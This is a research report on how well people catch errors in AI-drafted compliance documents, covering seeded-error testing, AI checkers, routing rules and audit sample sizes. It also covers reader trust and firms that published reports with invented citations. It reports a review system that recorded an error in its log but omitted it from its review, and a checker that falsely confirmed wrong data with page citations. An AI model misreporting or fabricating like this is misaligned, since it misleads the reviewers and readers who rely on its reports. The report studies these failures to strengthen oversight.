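Airports use seeded errors to test baggage screeners. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The software records whether the screener reports the weapon, then reveals that it was a test. Managers learn how often screeners find weapons, and screeners get practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see.

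A bank could do the same with drafts. Suppose it inserts one error into each of 50 copied past drafts, mixes them into the queue, and finds that reviewers correct 30 of them. The estimated catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 46 to 72 percent. With 200 seeded drafts and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to 53 to 67 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 50 percent, the bank would need nearly 400 seeded drafts from before the drop and nearly 400 from after it.

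The bank can also use the result to estimate how many real errors escaped. If reviewers corrected 48 real errors in 1,000 drafts and their catch rate was 60 percent, the drafts contained 48/0.6 = 80 errors, and 32 escaped. With the interval from 50 seeded drafts, the number of escaped errors could range from 18 to 56.

This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the planted errors but only 40 percent of the real ones, the 48 corrections imply that there were 120 real errors and that reviewers missed 72 of them.

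Reviewers could notice some planted errors without checking any facts, because the inserted text does not fit its surroundings. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into research papers. People who rated 50 of these contradictions found that 34 percent did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences.

Omissions are particularly hard to plant. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove all trace of selected facts from medical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. A SAR narrative may also mention an important date several times, so deleting one sentence may not create an omission.

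Reusing real errors from earlier drafts avoids the awkward wording, but the bank knows only the errors that somebody caught, which were probably the easier ones. Errors that a later audit found in approved documents would make a harder and more realistic test.

At the 11 minutes per draft calculated earlier for the hypothetical bank, reviewing 50 extra seeded drafts would take more than nine hours. Seeding could also put a false statement into a filed report, so the software must make it impossible to file a seeded draft.

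Seeding might raise the catch rate as well as measure it, because people find more targets when targets are common. If 10 of 1,000 drafts contain real errors, adding 50 drafts with planted errors raises the defective share from 1 percent to almost 6. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this makes document reviewers more alert.

### Running an AI checker first

An AI checker can correct or mark errors before a person opens the draft. Its value depends on its task and the information it can access.

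Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors of eight types into 55 conference papers, then asked two language models to review the papers. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors when told only to write a review, and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check the claims. With the first instruction, neither model noticed any reversed trend, such as a sentence reporting falling accuracy when the tables showed it rising. Both models are almost two years old, so current ones would probably find more.

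Newer review systems have also missed most planted errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested its own system and several others on 115 papers with one planted error each. Its own system's reviews mentioned 27 percent of the errors, compared with 15 to 21 percent for three systems that ran on a much larger model. In some cases, the system recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review. A bank that uses such a checker should therefore examine the log as well as the final list of problems.

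A narrower task gave much better results. For the highlighting experiment, Kamei and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each sentence with the source documents. It flagged all 104 sentences that contradicted the source or lacked support, and wrongly flagged 19 of 501 sound ones. The documents were fictional and GPT-5 had also generated the test material, so its accuracy on a bank's real customer files would probably be lower.

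Even with the source available, AI checkers are poor at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs on pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. The checkers gave the flawed note a lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50 percent. By contrast, the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages for Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

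Rewording the instructions or having several checkers vote did not solve the problem. Checking improved when the model first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 37 percent of the notes with omissions and 6 percent of the complete ones, which still leaves most omissions for the human reviewer to find.

An AI checker can also give false reassurance. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information taken from research documents, then had a model check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 cells whose contents had been swapped. It even cited page numbers as confirmation for the swapped cells, which would have given a reviewer good reason to move on.

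False reassurance can also mislead checkers. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from another tool, some of them false. A false note that a safety check was present reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposed problem and find it absent.

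A draft stating that "all amounts match the account records" might mislead an AI checker. Liu and Gao found that warnings in the instructions did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The greatest danger is that the checker misses the same errors as the model that wrote the draft, while its approval makes the human reviewer less careful. Suppose a checker removes half of the hypothetical bank's 80 errors. If reviewers still catch 60 percent of the remaining 40, only 16 escape, half as many as without the checker. But the remaining errors may be harder to find, and reviewers may relax because the draft has already passed a check. If their catch rate falls to 20 percent, 32 errors escape, the same number as without the checker, and at any lower rate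 even more escape.

Choosing a checker from a different developer reduces this risk. Running the same model twice offers less protection. The system in *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses GPT-5 to find mistakes in published papers, then again to discard false alarms. The second pass saves readers time, but it cannot recover mistakes the first pass missed. A bank can test whether a checker helps by giving reviewers drafts with planted errors, some with the checker and some without it.

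### Labels, training and responsibility

Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the draft takes almost no effort, but it may not change much. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) paid people with relevant expertise to edit research abstracts for a fictional conference. Some abstracts were written by AI and others by people, and the researchers told only some editors which kind they had.

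When editors didn't know whether a human or an AI had written an abstract, they changed the AI abstracts less, often because they found them more readable. The gap closed when the researchers revealed the source, mainly because editors made fewer changes to the human abstracts. Their editing of the AI abstracts changed little. The study counted edits, which don't show whether editors caught errors, because an editor can rewrite a sentence without noticing that it is false.

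More specific information may help reviewers catch more errors. In the test with AI reviewers described earlier, an accurate error rate led to much better checking than a general warning. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gave scholars a list of the kinds of error that language models make. Before they had the list, they rarely noticed invented citations, and one expert spotted one only because it involved the expert's own name. With the list, five experts found invented citations. However, they were also looking at AI answers for a second time and knew they were supposed to find errors, so the list may not explain all of the improvement.

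For a compliance team, such a list could include the four kinds of defect described earlier, with examples from the bank's own drafts. It is probably best to show the list during the review, because Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts given at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than earlier training did.

Experience may help too, though the evidence is thin. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians worked from AI drafts, one of which described a splint and dressing the patient had never received. Five physicians removed the false statement and the least experienced left it in, but one error is too little to tell how much experience matters.

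People also check more carefully when more is at stake. In one of their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the reward was higher.

Personal responsibility could have a similar effect, but it could also use up the time the AI was supposed to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They rated the drafts almost as good as their own work but reported no significant time savings, which the study attributes to their duty to verify everything they signed. The study did not count the errors they caught or include a group without that duty, so it cannot show that responsibility improved their checking.

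### Who took part in the tests

Professionals have tested some of these remedies, but none of the experiments described here used compliance staff.

| Remedy | Main participants | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Marking doubtful passages | 140 research professionals; three clinicians | Errors and omissions found |
| Making claims quick to check | Crowd workers solving mazes | Wrong suggestions accepted |
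| Deciding first | Crowd workers judging meals | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
| Seeded errors | No trial with document reviewers | – |
| AI checker | Mostly AI models without a human reviewer | Planted errors found |
| Source labels | Undergraduates to experienced researchers | Number of edits |
| List of error types | A small group of scholars | Types of error noticed |
| Payment for accuracy | Crowd workers solving mazes | Wrong suggestions accepted |
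| Personal responsibility | Three physicians, with no comparison group | Ratings of quality and time saved |

Marking doubtful passages has the best evidence from studies of professionals doing work similar to compliance drafting. The evidence for deciding first and for quick verification comes mainly from crowd workers on short tasks with one right answer. A bank should therefore test both on its own drafts, seeded with errors, before relying on them.

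## Which outputs can be released without individual review?

Before a bank decides which drafts to release unread, it needs to know how many its staff can read properly. Suppose the hypothetical bank has two reviewers who each spend five hours a day on drafts, for a total of 12,000 minutes over 20 working days. The table shows the effect of increasing the number of AI drafts without adding reviewers. It assumes that 8 percent of drafts are defective and uses Lijo's detection curve, with a mean of five minutes to find a defect.

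| Drafts per month | Minutes per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 91% | 7 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 70% | 48 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 45% | 176 |
| 12,000 | 1 | 18% | 786 |

When the number of drafts quadruples, about 24 times as many errors escape review. The real figures would probably be worse, because reviewers spend part of each review opening the case and recording the decision. At one minute per draft, a reviewer can do little more than click "approve".

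### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of pressure in software development. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The average active developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The total number tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

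The share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share they commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about 50 percent. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviewers made up for much of the decline in human review, with their coverage rising from 19 to 84 percent.

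The share of changes that developers later undid (reverted) did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss many defects and maintenance problems. Code also has automated tests, and users complain when it breaks. A false sentence in a SAR triggers neither a failed test nor a user complaint, so a bank would have even less reason to treat a lack of complaints as proof of quality.

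The pattern extends beyond one company's target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 completed code changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. For the heaviest AI users, it dropped below 30 percent. A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found no sign that using AI to review code removes the difficulty of reviewing so many changes, but this may be because overloaded teams are more likely to adopt it.

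### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that a particular draft contains an error, and v the cost of reviewing it. As before, s is the catch rate, c the later cost of an escaped error and R the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds.

A review helps only if the draft contains an error and the reviewer catches it, which has a probability of p × s. The bank then pays R instead of c. The expected saving is therefore p × s × (c − R), and the review is worthwhile if this is more than v. Dividing both sides by s(c − R) gives the routing rule, which is to review the draft if

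p > v / (s(c − R)).

If a review takes 12 minutes, the catch rate is 60 percent and c − R is 590 minutes, the threshold is 12/354, or about 3.4 percent.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent rule that counts every error left after review, including any the reviewer introduced. If the bank's reviewers introduce errors into 1 percent of correct drafts, the threshold rises to about 5 percent.

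A lower catch rate also raises the threshold, because a less effective review is worth less. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, like the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages, the threshold would be 6.1 percent. But a bank that simply applied this threshold would respond to weak reviewing by reviewing less. It should first try to make errors easier to find. Assuming that reviewers are perfect, as *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does for simplicity, is also a mistake, because it would put the threshold at 2 percent and send people drafts that aren't worth their time to review.

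At an average error rate of 8 percent, reviewing all of the bank's drafts is better than reviewing none. Routing can improve on this only if the bank can tell risky drafts from safe ones. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 drafts concern complex cases and contain 72 of the 80 errors, while the other 600 are routine and contain 8. The error rate is 18 percent for the complex drafts and 1.3 percent for the routine ones, so under the rule the bank releases the routine drafts unread.

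This saves 120 hours of review. Reviewers would have caught about five of the eight errors in those drafts, and these now take up 47 hours of staff time later, so the bank saves 73 hours overall. But escaped errors rise from 32 to 37. A bank may decide that no amount of staff time justifies five more false statements in regulatory filings, and for some documents the law requires review.

The rule also doesn't account for whether the bank has enough reviewers. If more drafts exceed the threshold than they can review, the bank can start with those that offer the largest expected saving per minute of review. These are not always the drafts most likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on the impact of the error, the cost of the review and whether a reviewer can do anything about the problem. For example, a narrative may be doubtful because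 the customer's records are missing, and rereading the narrative will not supply them.

Lonkar sets limits on both the error rate and the amount of review. If no threshold satisfies both, the system does not qualify for automatic release. The bank then needs more reviewers, fewer drafts or a better system.

### Estimating the chance of error

The simplest source for p is the model's own confidence, but models tend to report high confidence in nearly everything. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used a model to decide whether each change in a cancer patient's drugs began a new stage of treatment. The model rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 for 96 percent of its decisions.

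Past corrections, grouped by type of case, were a better guide. Clinicians had judged all 780 changes in the records of 136 patients, and the model disagreed with them on 56. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63 percent of the changes but 5 percent of the errors. Transplant cases made up 9 percent of the changes but 34 percent of the errors. This was because the right answer depended on why the patient had the transplant, which the records often did not state.

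Oni and colleagues estimate the chance of error for each type of decision as (e + 4π)/(n + 4), where n is the number of similar decisions clinicians have reviewed and e is the number they overturned. The starting estimate, π, reflects how consistently clinicians decide such cases and counts as much as four past decisions. If a bank's reviewers had corrected 3 of 16 narratives of one type and the starting estimate was 10 percent, the estimated chance of error would be 3.4/20, or 17 percent.

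In simulations, clinicians had to review 45 percent of patients to reduce the share of all patients with an error to 5 percent when they started with those most likely to have one. They had to review 62 percent when they followed the model's confidence and 82 percent when they chose patients at random.

The simulations treated the clinicians' decisions as correct. A bank's correction log contains only the errors its reviewers found, so error rates estimated from it would be too low. If reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, a correction rate of 17 percent implies that about 28 percent of those narratives were wrong.

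A bank can also have the model write a draft several times and treat disagreement between the versions as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the draft is correct. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three small open models questions about company filings and compared each answer with eight repeats. On one set of questions, 15 to 23 percent of the answers that all eight repeats agreed with were wrong, depending on the model. Current large models would make fewer mistakes, but repeats will not reveal an error if the model misreads a table in the same way each time.

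For one of these models, Wang also compared ways of choosing which fifth of the answers to review. Choosing at random caught 20 percent of the errors, and using the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true caught 37 percent. A classifier that read the model's internal activity caught 45 percent, so more than half of the errors would still have been in the answers nobody reviewed. The classifier also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank using a commercial service usually doesn't have, and it worked less well on a different set of questions.

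### Are the estimates right?

An estimate is calibrated if errors occur as often as it predicts. To test this, the bank groups drafts by their estimated chance of error, checks a random sample from each group against the records, and counts the errors. In a sample of 500 drafts rated at 2 percent, it should find about ten errors. If it finds 30, the true rate is about 6 percent, which is above the threshold, so drafts in that group need individual review.

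Two standard measures summarise the result. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates across the groups, weighted by group size. In the treatment study, it was 0.058 for the estimates based on past corrections and 0.278 for the model's own confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction and its outcome, which is 1 or 0.

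Both measures can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose 450 of the 500 drafts concern domestic payments and have an error rate of 1 percent, while the other 50 concern foreign trusts and have an error rate of 11 percent. The average is 2 percent, as predicted, and the rule releases all the trust drafts unread. Lonkar therefore recommends testing calibration separately for each document category and severity level.

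The estimate also has to apply to the whole unit the bank releases. If a narrative contains 20 facts, each with a 99.5 percent chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one fact is wrong is almost 10 percent.

Confident errors can make routing take more time than it saves. If the hypothetical bank's 600 routine drafts have a true error rate of 6 percent instead of 1.3 percent, they contain 36 errors, of which reviewers would have caught about 22. Those 22 lead to 212 hours of later work, compared with the 120 hours the bank saved by not reviewing the drafts. Because nobody reads these drafts, the errors never enter the correction log, and the estimated error rate for routine cases stays low.

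### Routing by harm

A bank can instead decide what to review by how much damage an error could do. A person then reads the most sensitive documents regardless of the model's confidence, which protects the bank against errors made with high confidence, but reviewers also spend time on many sound drafts.

The routing rule already accounts for harm through c. The threshold is 40 percent if an error in an internal summary takes 50 minutes longer to deal with later than during review, but about 0.3 percent if a false accusation in a SAR takes 5,900 minutes longer. A single threshold for all documents would therefore be wrong for most of them.

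The harm an error causes depends on both the type of document and how the organisation uses the information. On Lonkar's five-level scale, a wrong date might rank in the middle if people use it only for searching, but at the top if it determines a filing deadline. Lonkar also sets separate error limits for critical items such as amounts and account numbers. With only an average score, many correct descriptions could offset a payment attributed to the wrong person.

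*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a code review system that combines both approaches. A model predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident. Meta first made the safest 25 percent of changes eligible for automated approval, then raised the limit to 50 percent. The changes also have to pass other automated checks.

Some rules concern harm or past performance. Human-written changes to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial reporting, are not eligible for automatic release. Each set of instructions for an AI coding tool needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. Each set also has a daily limit on automatic releases.

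The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000 of them. Compared with other changes, the released ones caused incidents a fiftieth as often, and developers reverted them a third as often. But the system had selected them for low risk, so the comparison doesn't show how many problems human reviewers would have prevented.

### Automated checks on public funding applications

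A Portuguese programme that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements is an example closer to compliance work. It received about 80,000 applications, with an average of 11 supporting documents each. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that reads these documents and compares them with the application form. If the invoice shows the amount the applicant claimed, the system marks the item "No Verification Needed". If the amounts differ, it flags the item for a manual check.

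The researchers tested the system on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications and concluded that, on average, 76 percent of the checks needed no human involvement. They counted a check in this group if its result was correct or "clearly incorrect in an interpretable way", such as a misplaced digit or a wrong capital letter. Someone had to know the right answer to make that judgement, so the 76 percent figure can't be used to identify in advance which results are safe to leave unchecked.

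The definition would also be too loose for a bank, where a misplaced digit can turn $9,000 into $90,000. It is also hard to reconcile with the study's other main result, that 88 percent of outputs were accurate. If accurate outputs need no human review, the share needing none should be at least 88 percent, not 76. The figures may differ because the 76 percent is an average across sections of the application, but the study does not explain the difference.

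The remaining errors fell into four groups. Minor errors included misspellings and false alerts that evaluators could recognise immediately. Some results flagged a problem that did not exist, which took up staff time, and others came from files that the system could not read properly. The most serious errors were real discrepancies that the system failed to flag, which the study describes as rare. These misses matter most for unreviewed release, because evaluators are not expected to check results marked "No Verification Needed". The designers had prioritised avoiding false alarms, which add to the workload.

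The 76 percent is a share of fields, and the test applications had about 35 fields each. If each field independently had a 24 percent chance of needing human review, almost every application would need it. In practice, every output went to human evaluators as a recommendation, and their productivity rose by about 20 percent. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 percent after the system was introduced. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign of fewer mistakes, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a different mix of applications.

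### How many clean audits are enough?

Before releasing a type of draft unread, a bank can audit a random sample. If the sample contains no errors, the bank can set an upper limit on the error rate, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n independent drafts are all clean is (1 − q)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below q, the bank needs enough clean drafts to bring this chance down to 5 percent, which is about 3/q drafts when q is small.

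| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Hours at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% (the routing threshold) | 87 | 17 |
| 0.85% (Lijo's threshold for checking) | 352 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599 |

The 140 error-free briefs in Lijo's experiment therefore show only that the error rate was below about 2.1 percent. Even that bound is too low, because the briefs came from 20 sets of company filings. Drafts that share a source or template tend to be right or wrong together, so 352 narratives about ten customers provide much less evidence than 352 about different customers.

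A system with a true error rate of 0.2 percent, less than a quarter of the 0.85 percent limit, still has about an even chance of failing the test by producing at least one error in 352 drafts. A bank that wants to allow for one error should plan a sample of about 560 from the start. If it instead keeps auditing until the result looks good, it can no longer claim 95 percent confidence.

The calculation also assumes that auditors find every error. If they catch only 60 percent, the bank needs almost 590 apparently clean drafts to support the same claim. The bank can measure how many errors auditors miss by planting known errors in the drafts.

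The count has to restart when the model or prompt changes, because the new system may have a different error rate. It also has to restart for a new type of case, because a clean record on cash deposits is weak evidence of accuracy on trade finance. Lonkar would also require a new qualification after a change to the document template, the automated checks or the release threshold. These restarts make unreviewed release impractical for rare documents. If a bank writes 200 of a certain report each year and changes its model annually, the count will never reach 352.

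For common documents, the bank can run the new version in what Lonkar calls shadow mode, where it produces drafts that nobody uses. Auditors can then build a new count while the old process continues.

After release begins, the bank still has to audit some of the drafts that the rule exempts from review, because their error rate can't be reliably inferred from the riskier drafts that reviewers already read. Each month, the bank could hold back a random 5 percent of its 600 routine drafts, or 30, and audit them before release so that it can still correct any errors. Collecting a sample of 352 drafts would take about a year, but if the true error rate were 6 percent, the first month's sample would have an 84 percent chance of containing at least one error.

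## Does human review make the output more credible?

An investigator who reads a suspicious activity report usually cannot see how the bank reviewed it. If the investigator believes the report more because a person approved it, there are three possible reasons. The reviewer may have removed errors, so the report is more likely to be right. The approval may give the investigator a person to question and, if necessary, to blame. Or the approval may reassure the investigator regardless of what the reviewer did.

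### When a sign-off deserves belief

The best reason to believe a reviewed document is that the reviewer removed errors from it, but a reader cannot tell from the signature how many. The table shows this for the hypothetical bank, where 80 of 1,000 drafts are defective. The table excludes errors that reviewers introduce.

| What the reviewer does before signing | Documents released with an error | Chance that a document is free of error |
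|---|---|---|
| Signs without reading | 80 | 92.0% |
| Catches a third of the errors | 53 | 94.7% |
| Catches 60 percent | 32 | 96.8% |
| Catches 90 percent | 8 | 99.2% |

All four banks can put the same line at the bottom of the page. To judge how far to trust it, the reader needs either evidence of what share of errors the reviewers catch, such as the results of a test with seeded errors, or a way to check some of the statements against their sources.

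Holding a person accountable for the document can give readers two other reasons to trust it. Fear of blame may make the reviewer more careful, although there is little evidence for this. Readers may also be able to claim a refund or damages if the document is wrong, which makes it safer to rely on but no more accurate. That protection helps a client who paid for a report, but it does little for a bank customer wrongly described in a suspicious activity report (SAR), because the customer doesn't know the report exists.

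Credibility also depends on whether the reviewer can answer questions. A reviewer who opened the account records can explain where a figure came from, but one who only read the draft can do little more than repeat it.

People can find a text convincing even if nobody is accountable for it. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI for real legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. They point out that a lawyer's client does not have to judge the advice alone, because lawyers are licensed, have professional duties and are liable for mistakes, while AI advice comes with none of these safeguards. A minority of the users checked the advice, for example by asking several models or the forum. Most accounts mentioned no check, and Owens and colleagues conclude that these users relied on the advice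 because it read like a lawyer's and was reassuring. Some of them may have checked it without saying so.

Reassurance does harm when it stops readers from checking for themselves. Suppose the people who receive the bank's drafts find half of the errors in unsigned drafts but only a tenth of those in signed ones. Without any review, they miss 40 of the 80 errors. If reviewers catch a third of the errors and sign every draft, 53 errors reach the readers, who miss 48 of them. That is eight more than without review, even though the reviewers removed 27. With these invented rates, reviewers have to catch more than 44 percent of the errors before signed review leaves fewer unnoticed errors than no review.

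### What readers do when they learn about the AI

Most experiments on this subject compare readers who learn that someone used AI with readers who do not. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 such experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every one, participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students placed 16 percent less trust in a professor who used AI for grading, investors placed 18 percent less in a firm whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients placed 20 percent less in graphic designers who disclosed it.

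Trust fell even among participants who read that a person had reviewed the AI's output, and among those who read that the AI had only proofread the text. Mentioning human review therefore did not cancel the trust penalty, though it may have made it smaller. Ober gives no figures comparing "I used AI" with "I used AI and a person reviewed the output", which would be needed to find out.

According to the abstract of *The transparency dilemma*, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

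Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examines why trust falls. They analysed written interviews, then ran and repeated an experiment with short fictional scenarios. Readers who learned of AI use found the work less typical of how people do such a job, saw less commitment in it (effort and a sense of responsibility), and doubted whether it reflected the person's own judgement. Together, these impressions accounted for the loss of trust.

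A careful review could resolve readers' doubts about effort and judgement if they believe it took place. It would not change the impression that using AI is unusual, though that impression may weaken as more people use AI. None of the three impressions is about whether the text is correct. Schilke and Reimann define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions, so a reader could lose trust in the writer and still believe the text is correct.

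Other experiments also suggest that a human partner does not automatically make AI text more credible. Glessmer (2025) quotes a study by Shekar and colleagues in which people rated AI answers to medical questions at least as highly as doctors' answers, but trusted the same answer more when the label named a doctor. The label "doctor assisted by AI" brought no significant improvement.

*The authenticity penalty* (2026) describes 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants, who tended to value creative writing less if they believed that AI had been involved. Describing the text as a collaboration between a person and an AI did not remove this penalty. But people read poems and stories partly for the author's own voice, which is not a reason to read a SAR. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study with 261 participants, found the largest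 losses in social and interpersonal writing. The penalty for a formal report may therefore be smaller.

The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) also found lower trust when AI was involved. In experiments with real payments, investors adjusted their expectations towards an analyst's forecast, but by less if the analyst had used AI. Calling the tool ChatGPT instead of "AI" did not help and may have increased their distrust. The forecasts still came from human analysts, so a person's involvement was not enough to restore trust, although the experiments were not designed to test the effect of telling investors that a person had reviewed the AI's output.

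Two results point the other way. Yang, Allen and colleagues showed texts to managers at a leading consulting firm, who could not tell which ones a person had written with the help of a GPT model. The managers rated the content higher when they knew the model had been used. In an experiment on educational texts, an AI label sharply reduced trust, but adding the words "human-edited" restored it to about the level of unlabeled texts.

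The findings may differ because the researchers asked different questions. Yang and colleagues had managers judge the content, while Schilke and Reimann mostly asked about trust in the person or firm behind it. A manager may think a GPT model improves a report and still think less of the analyst who used it.

No published experiment appears to have tested how auditors or regulators respond to the same AI-drafted disclosure with and without a statement about human oversight. They might respond differently from the participants in these studies, because scepticism is part of their job and they can demand the records behind a document. This is a guess, though, and an examiner with hundreds of filings to read has good reason to look for a quick sign of quality.

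### What the Consult evaluation found

The UK government's Consult tool uses a language model to find themes in public responses to consultations, and policymakers decide which themes to use. In their paper on DOCUEVAL, Zhang and colleagues cite studies of Consult as showing that "structured human oversight significantly improves public trust and acceptance" of AI-driven evaluations.

The cited source, Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, does not show this. Nesta, a British research foundation, brought together 144 members of the public in 18 small groups in May and June 2025. In sessions of about three and a half hours, participants watched videos about AI and about Consult, discussed the benefits and risks, and voted.

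At the end, 60 percent felt positive about the government's use of the tool and 18 percent felt negative, but only 42 percent were comfortable with the level of risk. The groups judged the tool only with human oversight, so the evaluation cannot show how much the oversight changed anyone's opinion.

The share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly did rise during the sessions, from 34 to 45 percent, which Nesta attributes to the process as a whole. They had spent an afternoon learning about the subject from balanced material, and any part of that could have changed their minds. Few people who receive an official document get such an introduction. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a later poll of more than 2,000 UK adults, in which 40 percent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and 41 percent thought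 AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all.

The evaluation does show that people want oversight. When participants chose up to three safety measures that mattered most to them, 85 percent included it. Nesta writes that these people thought oversight was "necessary", which is a slightly stronger claim than their answers support. Participants also said human involvement was one of the things they liked about the tool.

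Their comments suggest that they wanted a review that finds errors and that somebody can examine afterwards, not just a label. They wanted experienced staff to do the checking, and to check more of the responses when a consultation was sensitive or local. More than half also chose clear records.

### When review fails in public

Since 2025, several large professional firms have had to explain false statements in their reports. Deloitte, KPMG and PwC audit companies' accounts as well as giving advice, so clients pay them partly because other people believe what they sign.

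Deloitte's Australian firm had to repay part of its fee for a welfare report that cited nonexistent papers and misquoted a court. A month after that became news, a Canadian newspaper, the *Independent*, found similar errors in a 526-page Deloitte report on health care staffing. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid just under $1.6 million for the report and published it in May 2025.

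Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that Deloitte's report used invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. It credited real researchers with work they had not done and with co-authors they had never worked with. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, was cited for a paper that does not exist, and knew only three of her six supposed co-authors as colleagues. Paoli does not say how many citations were false in total.

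Deloitte Canada said that "a small number of citation corrections" did not affect the findings. It said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support some of the research citations. It did not explain in its statement how the citations had passed review. When the story appeared, the report was still on the government's website and there was no mention of a refund.

Deloitte defended the findings of both reports, and those findings may be correct. But a reader who believed a conclusion because of a cited study no longer has that reason if the study does not exist. Besides correcting the footnote, the firm would need to show what other evidence supports the conclusion.

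In October 2025 KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents that contained false descriptions of real organisations. In comments to the Financial Times, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, UBS and Britain's National Health Service disputed the report's account of how they used AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had identified the inaccuracies and blamed hallucinations. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began an investigation.

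GPTZero then published findings on July 28, 2026 about four PwC reports on the Middle East, dated 2024 to 2026, according to the Chinese-language IT之家's *报道称普华永道《转型治理》报告有 84% 概率完全由 AI 生成* (2026). The reports contained fake footnotes and made-up sources, and one web address ended in "chatgpt.com", which anyone who read the footnotes could have spotted. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, counts PwC as the last of the four largest accounting firms to have such a case. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes the reports as marketing meant to win consulting work in the region.

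In November 2026 the consulting firm Accenture faced a similar accusation. Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, puts the number of fictitious citations and case studies at up to 15.

GPTZero gains customers when such stories appear, so its AI-detection scores and its findings of missing sources need to be judged separately. Its software gave one PwC report an 84 percent probability of being entirely AI-generated. That is an estimate of who wrote the text, so a well-reviewed AI draft with no errors could get the same score. Anyone can check whether a source is missing, however, and TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* notes that several publications, including the Financial Times, confirmed the errors in PwC's reports.

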